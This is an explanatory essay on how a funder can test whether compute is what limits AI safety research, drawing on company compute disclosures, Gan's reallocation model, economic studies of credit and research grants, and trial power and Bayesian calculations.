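The figures Anthropic published in September 2026 also cover how it divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This percentage excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all the company's compute must have been smaller.

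A single week may be unrepresentative if safety teams work in bursts. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. The 6% could equally reflect a safety team that has all the compute it can use or one whose managers refuse its requests for more every week. Outsiders would need to know how much compute the team requested and what work it couldn't do without that compute to tell which is true.

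*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reported that demand had historically exceeded capacity. An extra hour of compute for safety research therefore usually means an hour less for customers or for developing new models, so the company has reason to think carefully about every hour. A foundation that rents GPUs for an outside group gives up only the rental price.

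In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute its AI systems needed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge. Monitoring checks what AI systems do while they work, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats it separately from alignment research. A company could use a lot of compute for monitoring and still give its alignment researchers very little.

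Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose much fuller disclosure. Each company would log all its computing jobs, with the GPU-hours, chip type and purpose of each, and publish the totals. The main aim is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable AI. Companies would have an incentive to mislabel this work, but Dean and Larsen argue that additional audits could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be tolerable for a category that uses half of the compute, but if it were 6% of all compute, it could be as large as the whole safety budget.

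### Gan's model of dividing compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up compute if a company expands its safety research. His model follows one company for 18 months, during which its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts in every field. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the compute, customers 45% and safety research 5%. In this scenario, people have a 75% chance of losing control of AI.

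In one policy, the company takes compute only from customers, cutting their share to 35.2% and raising safety research's share to 14.8%. The risk falls to 57.7%. If the company concentrates the extra safety research in the early months, the risk falls to about 51%, because knowledge gained early provides protection for longer.

Taking compute from capability research instead of from customers slows progress and gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will eventually free. Gan finds that taking compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research only if customers would get more than 63.5% of the compute once the research ends.

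These results depend on what safety compute achieves, which Gan had to assume. He sets the speed at which safety researchers learn, compared with their speed at the original 5% share, to:

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from studying the models it has released. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by about 21%, and raising the share to 14.8% speeds it up by about 36%.

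To estimate how much this learning reduces the danger, Gan used a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the example, the risk is 75% if companies go at full speed and 40% if they have to show that each step is safe before taking it. Gan treated the second case as a 12-month pause at the beginning and set the value of safety research so that this pause would lower the risk to 40%. This implies that one year of safety research at the original share divides all later danger by about 2.8.

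Gan writes that his numbers show what those judgements imply and are not estimates. He also tests other values. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the 63.5% threshold would fall to 38.2%, so customers would be the cheaper source in more cases.

The model is useful for comparing sources of compute once someone has decided what safety compute is worth. It can't show that safety research is short of compute, because that is one of its assumptions. The formula also leaves out the number of researchers, so tripling the compute speeds up learning by the same percentage whether the safety team has five people or 500. A funder choosing between GPUs and salaries would have to measure how much extra compute speeds up learning, which Gan assumed.

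## Testing a bottleneck by relaxing it

Gan had to assume how much safety research would speed up with extra compute. A funder could measure this by giving some groups extra compute and comparing what they produce with the work of similar groups that got none. Economists have run tests like this on bank credit, cash and research grants, and two economists have studied supercomputer time.

### Firms that want cheap loans and firms that need them

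A firm can truthfully complain about credit even if more credit wouldn't help it produce more. In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?*, Banerjee and Duflo (2014) studied Indian firms that paid their bank about 16% interest, while informal lenders charged roughly 30% to 60%. Any firm that borrows at 40% would like more of the bank's money at 16%. Banerjee and Duflo call a firm *rationed* if it wants more credit at the bank's rate than the bank will lend, and *constrained* if it can't borrow as much as it wants even at the highest rate it pays.

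When the bank offers to lend more, a firm that is only rationed uses the new loan to replace a more expensive one, so it saves interest but doesn't produce more, while a constrained firm keeps its other loans and expands.

The same test works for compute. Suppose each group in this table rents 10,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour before a funder gives it some free hours.

| Group | Free hours | Hours it still rents | Total hours |
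|---|---|---|---|
| Already rents all it wants | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Wants more but can't get it | 4,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Already rents all it wants | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |

The first two groups both use all 4,000 free hours, so the funder can tell them apart only by their total compute use. In the last row, even a group that was not short of compute uses more, because the gift is larger than all the compute it rented before. A funder should therefore test with gifts smaller than the amount of compute a group already uses.

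Banerjee and Duflo used two changes in Indian lending rules. Banks had to make at least 40% of their loans to "priority" borrowers, including small firms. In January 1998 the government raised the size limit for small firms from 6.5 million to 30 million rupees of plant and machinery, and in January 2000 it cut the limit to 10 million. Banerjee and Duflo collected data on 249 firms from one bank's files and compared the 93 above the old limit with smaller firms that were eligible throughout.

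After 1998, bank lending, sales and profits all sped up for the larger firms relative to the smaller ones. All three fell back for the firms that lost eligibility in 2000. Banerjee and Duflo found no sign that firms were merely replacing other loans. They estimate that an extra rupee of credit raised profit before interest by 1.05 rupees, which means many of these firms must have been severely constrained. The reversal makes the result more convincing, because any other cause would have to have helped larger firms in 1998 and hurt them in 2000.

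Comparing firms with large and small loans would have given a much lower estimate of the return, because the bank tended to lend most to its least successful clients. Banerjee and Duflo suspect that loan officers were trying to save some of them from bankruptcy. A funder that gives extra compute to struggling groups would similarly underestimate its effect if it compared groups with more and less compute.

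Research groups differ from firms because a group that replaces 4,000 rented hours of compute with free ones can spend the $12,000 it saves on an assistant. Its output may then rise even though it uses no more compute. The funder therefore needs to track both the group's output and how it spends its other money.

### Random grants to small businesses

In *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) studied 408 very small Sri Lankan firms, such as grocery stalls and bicycle repairers, and gave some of them, chosen at random, about $100 or $200 in cash or equipment. The smaller grant was roughly half of a typical firm's capital.

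The extra capital earned 4.6% to 5.3% a month, or 55% to 63% a year, well above market interest rates. Estimates for the same firms made without using the random grants were less than half as high, probably because a small firm's capital is hard to measure exactly.

Returns varied widely around the average. They were higher for more able owners and for those with fewer wage earners in the household, while firms owned by women showed no positive return. An alignment trial could similarly show that compute helps on average when it helps only some groups. If the trial were too small to show which ones, the funder would give compute to everyone.

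De Mel and colleagues also included firms that had never applied for a loan. A trial among groups that apply for compute would measure how compute affects applicants, who probably have more use for it than other groups. Such a trial would help a funder choose among applicants, but it couldn't show what limits the whole field.

### What winning a research grant adds

Research funders usually rank applications and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so comparing their later work shows the effect of funding almost as well as awarding grants by lottery would. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

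Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used this approach to study applications to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. Because the NIH sometimes funds applications out of order, they used an applicant's position relative to the funding cutoff to predict who was funded, instead of comparing winners and losers directly. They found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 7%.

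Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, note that the result fits with unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that $1.7 million buys one paper. Suppose a winner gets $1 million and the average loser raises $800,000 from other sources. The comparison then measures the effect of only $200,000. It correctly shows the difference this funder's grant made, but greatly understates how much the research depends on money.

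Energy start-ups in the United States gained far more from much smaller grants. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. In a typical competition, officials ranked 11 firms and one or two won. The officials ranked the firms without knowing how many would win, so they couldn't deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff.

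A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations from other patents, by about 250% from an average of 12. It also raised employment by about 19% and revenue by 15%. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the grant raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), found stronger effects among firms with less access to finance, as one would expect if lack of money limited them.

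First-stage winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20 but had no significant effect on employment or revenue. The first stage produced about 30 extra citation-weighted patents for $150,000 and the second produced 20 for $1 million, so the first produced about ten times as many per dollar. This comparison is rough because some of the first grant's effect may come from the second grant it made possible. But Howell also found that the first-stage effect on patents shrank by 20% with each award a firm had already won, which may mean that further grants add little once a shortage has been relieved.

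A lottery makes winners and losers comparable, but its results can still be inconclusive. New Zealand's Health Research Council began choosing at random among shortlisted applicants for its small Explorer Grants in 2013. Researchers later followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.39. The grants could have reduced publications by a third or raised them by more than a third, so the comparison can't show whether money was the bottleneck.

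A grant can also help its winner without leading to more research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for early-career awards in Britain, adjusting for differences between them. It found no significant effect on publications or citations, but winners later raised much more research money. If other equally good scientists would otherwise have received that money, the award mainly changed who got the money.

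All these comparisons miss effects on other people. If losers use a method that a winner publishes, their output rises too and the grant looks less useful than it was. The grant can also look more useful than it was, for example if the winner hires away a loser's best engineer. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* by comparing whole areas of medical research. They found that NIH funding for an area increased patenting by private companies, which a comparison of individual applicants would not have shown.

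### A natural experiment with supercomputer time

Boudou and McKeon studied XSEDE, the national programme that allocated US supercomputer time until ACCESS replaced it in 2022. A committee first judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Because demand always exceeded supply, staff then used a formula to cut the awards. Two projects with the same needs could therefore receive different amounts of time, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter.

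The analysis covers 711 projects from 2015 to 2022, which received an average of 90% of the compute the committee thought they needed. Boudou and McKeon found that an extra ten percentage points led to about 15% more papers, after accounting for project size, field, starting year and funding source. Researchers with more compute also worked on newer and less popular topics. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in journals of similar quality.

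This is the most relevant of these studies for a funder of compute, but the 15% may be too high. A project that goes from 85% to 95% of its needs gets about 12% more compute, so papers rose faster than compute did. That could happen if some simulations can't run at all on a reduced award. It could also happen because Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that credited XSEDE or that researchers reported to it. A researcher who was short of computing time might have finished a paper on her university's machines without mentioning XSEDE, which would leave it out of the count.

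Boudou and McKeon argue that few researchers had alternatives to the free computing hours, and several users told them that university clusters were too small. The largest fields in the data were materials research and biophysics. An alignment group that can rent GPUs has more alternatives, so extra free hours may add less to its output.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied a field closer to alignment, analysing 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that reported more GPU power received somewhat more citations on several measures, but GPU power explained little of the variation in citations. This doesn't contradict the XSEDE result, because researchers choose projects that fit their GPUs. A paper written with four GPUs may be as good as one written with 400, even if more GPUs would have let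 both groups write another paper. The study also can't include projects that researchers never finished for lack of compute.

| Study | Extra input | How it formed the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Duflo | Bank credit | Changes in lending rules | Return of about 105% before interest |
| De Mel and colleagues | $100 or $200 | Random choice | Return of 55% to 63% a year |
| Jacob and Lefgren | NIH grant of about $1.7 million | Applicants near the funding line | About one more paper in five years |
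| Howell | Grant of up to $150,000 | Applicants near the funding line | About 250% more citation-weighted patents |
| Explorer Grants | Small research grant | Lottery | No clear effect on papers |
| Boudou and McKeon | Ten points more of the compute a project needed | Cuts made by formula | About 15% more papers |

The effects differ partly because the recipients had different alternatives. A young energy firm with no investors can't easily replace a lost grant, while an established medical researcher often can. The size of the award relative to what the recipient already has also matters. Some alignment groups could replace a lost grant and others couldn't easily do so, so neither the NIH result nor the energy result is a reliable forecast for the whole field.

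### How many groups a trial would need

Suppose alignment groups finish an average of ten experiments a year, with a standard deviation of five. (The standard deviation measures how much groups differ from one another.) If extra compute lets a group finish 1.5 more, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of groups needed in each arm is

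2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Groups per arm | Groups in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 |

The field probably doesn't have 350 suitable groups. By one estimate, about 70 organisations were doing technical AI safety research in 2025, with roughly 600 full-time staff, though some organisations contain several teams and the estimate leaves out many university groups. The Alignment Project's 800 applications show that more people would take part if funding were available, but its reviewers shortlisted only 101.

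There would be enough compute for such a test. Nvidia has pledged $250 million in compute to AI safety researchers in Britain over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At $3 per GPU-hour, a tenth of one year's supply would give 175 groups about 9,500 hours each.

A trial with 60 groups, the number of projects the Alignment Project funded, would have only about a 21% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. An estimate would have to exceed 0.5 to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate would overstate that effect by at least two-thirds.

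Comparing compute with salaries is harder still. If $50,000 of compute raises output by 0.3 standard deviations and $50,000 of salary money raises it by 0.15, the trial has to detect a difference of 0.15, which takes about 700 groups per arm. A trial that only compares compute with no help needs fewer groups, but it can't show which input is the better purchase.

Adjusting for each group's earlier output reduces the number of groups needed. If last year's output and this year's have a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 90 groups per arm instead of 175.

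Many applicants accept funding lotteries. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports that 25% of surveyed Explorer Grant applicants thought random selection inappropriate for those grants. Winners were more favourable than losers. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) reports that, in a scheme that held the lottery before peer review, about half of applicants preferred this approach to the conventional method. The scheme's estimated costs were 68% lower than those of conventional review. A funder could limit the lottery to proposals that its reviewers can't tell apart in quality, so that a clearly better proposal never loses by chance.

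### Random timing and top-ups within a group

A funder that plans to help every group can still randomise who receives help first. Half the groups could get extra compute in January and the rest in July, and the funder could compare the two halves' output between those dates. De Mel and colleagues awarded grants on two dates and surveyed the firms every three months for two years.

However, a group that knows its compute will arrive in July may postpone its largest experiments, which would make the January groups look better than they should. The Sri Lankan firms that missed the first round didn't know whether they would win in the second. An alignment funder could also keep the dates secret, though this would make it harder for groups to plan.

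The funder could reduce the number of groups it needs much further by comparing each group with itself, which cancels out the large differences in size and skill between groups. Each group would receive a top-up in one of two quarters, chosen at random. If a group's output in the two quarters has a correlation of 0.7, the funder would need about 53 groups in total, instead of 350, to detect an effect of 0.3. Repeating the procedure over another two quarters would cut the number to about 27. METR similarly randomised whether each developer could use AI on each task.

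A group might use the free compute to run its April experiments in March. The top-up would then seem to raise output, even though the group finishes no more over the year. The funder can reduce this problem by leaving a gap between the quarters it compares and checking whether output drops after a top-up ends. A one-quarter top-up also can't show what a group would do with a lasting supply of compute, such as hire an engineer or start a more ambitious project.

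### What to count as progress

All these calculations assume that the funder can measure output. Finished experiments are easy to count within a quarter, but a group with extra compute can finish more of them without learning anything useful. Papers take longer, and the XSEDE study found that more compute led to more papers with fewer citations. Whether a funder considers that a success could depend on whether it counts papers or citations per paper.

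Counting publications also penalises research with uncertain results. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes failed experiments that led to new methods and null results that changed the next proposal. Most monitoring systems don't record these gains. In alignment, showing convincingly that a popular safety method doesn't work could be worth more than several papers that extend it.

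Outside researchers could instead judge the results without knowing which groups received compute. But their judgements are noisy, as Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals showed. If half of the variation in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations looks like 0.21, and the trial needs 350 groups per arm instead of 175. Having several reviewers discuss and score each result would reduce the noise but take more reviewer time.

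A funder could use two measures, such as finished experiments and reviewers' scores, and say in advance which one will decide the question. Otherwise it can easily pick whichever one shows an effect.

### Combining a survey answer with usage records

Most funders will have to decide without a conclusive trial, but several pieces of weak evidence can together amount to strong evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The funder multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

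The numbers in this example are illustrative because no one has measured these ratios for alignment groups. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that compute is or isn't a group's bottleneck. In a survey, 70% of groups limited by compute name it as their bottleneck, but so do 50% of other groups. If the group names compute, the likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4. The odds that compute is its bottleneck then rise from 1 to 1.4, and the probability rises from 50% to 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58%.

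The funder then learns that the group has used most of its compute allocation. If 80% of groups limited by compute do this, and 40% of other groups do, the ratio is 2. The odds rise to 2.8 and the probability to 74%.

This second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among groups that are limited by compute, and also among groups that are not. In both cases, groups that complain about compute must be no more likely than the rest to use most of their allocation. But a group that exaggerates its need in a survey may well run extra jobs to make the claim look true. Suppose that 64% of the groups that complain without being limited by compute use most of their allocation, rather than 40%. The table shows both scenarios for 200 groups.

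| Groups that remain | Limited by compute | Not limited by compute | Probability that compute is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Those that answer "compute" | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| Those that also use most of their allocation, if independent | 56 | 20 | 74% |
| The same, if exaggerators also run extra jobs | 56 | 32 | 64% |

With this dependence, the usage record has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If the record only repeated what the survey had already shown, the probability would stay at 58%. Dependence can also strengthen the second piece of evidence. For example, if most mistaken complaints came from groups with chips they couldn't use, those groups would leave their allocations unused, and heavy use would have a likelihood ratio above 2.

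If the group answers "compute" but leaves most of its allocation unused, the second ratio is 20% ÷ 60%, or a third. The probability then falls to 32%, assuming the evidence is independent. A funder that checks usage records only when it wants to support a survey answer will end up too confident.

By the same arithmetic, a null result from a small trial is weak evidence. Suppose a funder is 74% sure that compute would raise output by 0.3 standard deviations, and thinks the only alternative is no effect. A trial of 60 groups would miss a real effect of that size 79% of the time, so if it found no significant increase, the probability would fall only to 69%. The same result from a trial of 350 groups would lower it to about 37%.

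### From a survey to a small trial

A funder can collect the evidence in order of cost and stop when nothing it might learn would change what it buys:

1. **Survey the groups.** The funder asks about projects that groups recently dropped, and includes a scope test. This takes a few weeks and may be enough to rule out an input that almost no one could use.
2. **Offer a real choice.** Each group chooses between, say, $20,000 for salaries and a fixed number of GPU-hours, and receives what it chooses, with no effect on its later grants.
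3. **Check the usage records.** Over the next few months, the funder looks at total compute from all sources, idle time and any hours that groups sell back. If free hours only replace rented ones, compute probably isn't what limits the group.
4. **Randomise a small top-up.** If the choice between inputs is still unclear and a lot of money depends on it, the funder gives groups extra compute in randomly chosen quarters. Adding quarters with extra salary money would let it compare the two inputs, but would take more groups or more time.

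The fourth step could cost about $810,000 if 27 groups each received 5,000 extra GPU-hours in two of four quarters. Much of that would pay for useful research if compute really is scarce. But the trial would take a year, and the result could be out of date by then if AI agents had changed how the groups work.

Whether to run the trial depends on how much the funder would lose by choosing the wrong input. Suppose it has $10 million to spend and is 74% sure that compute is the better purchase. The right input would produce $12 million worth of research, and the wrong one $6 million. If the funder buys compute now, it has a 26% chance of losing that $6 million difference, so even a perfect trial would be worth at most $1.56 million on average. With only $500,000 to spend, a perfect trial would be worth at most $78,000 on average, and the funder should buy the compute without one.
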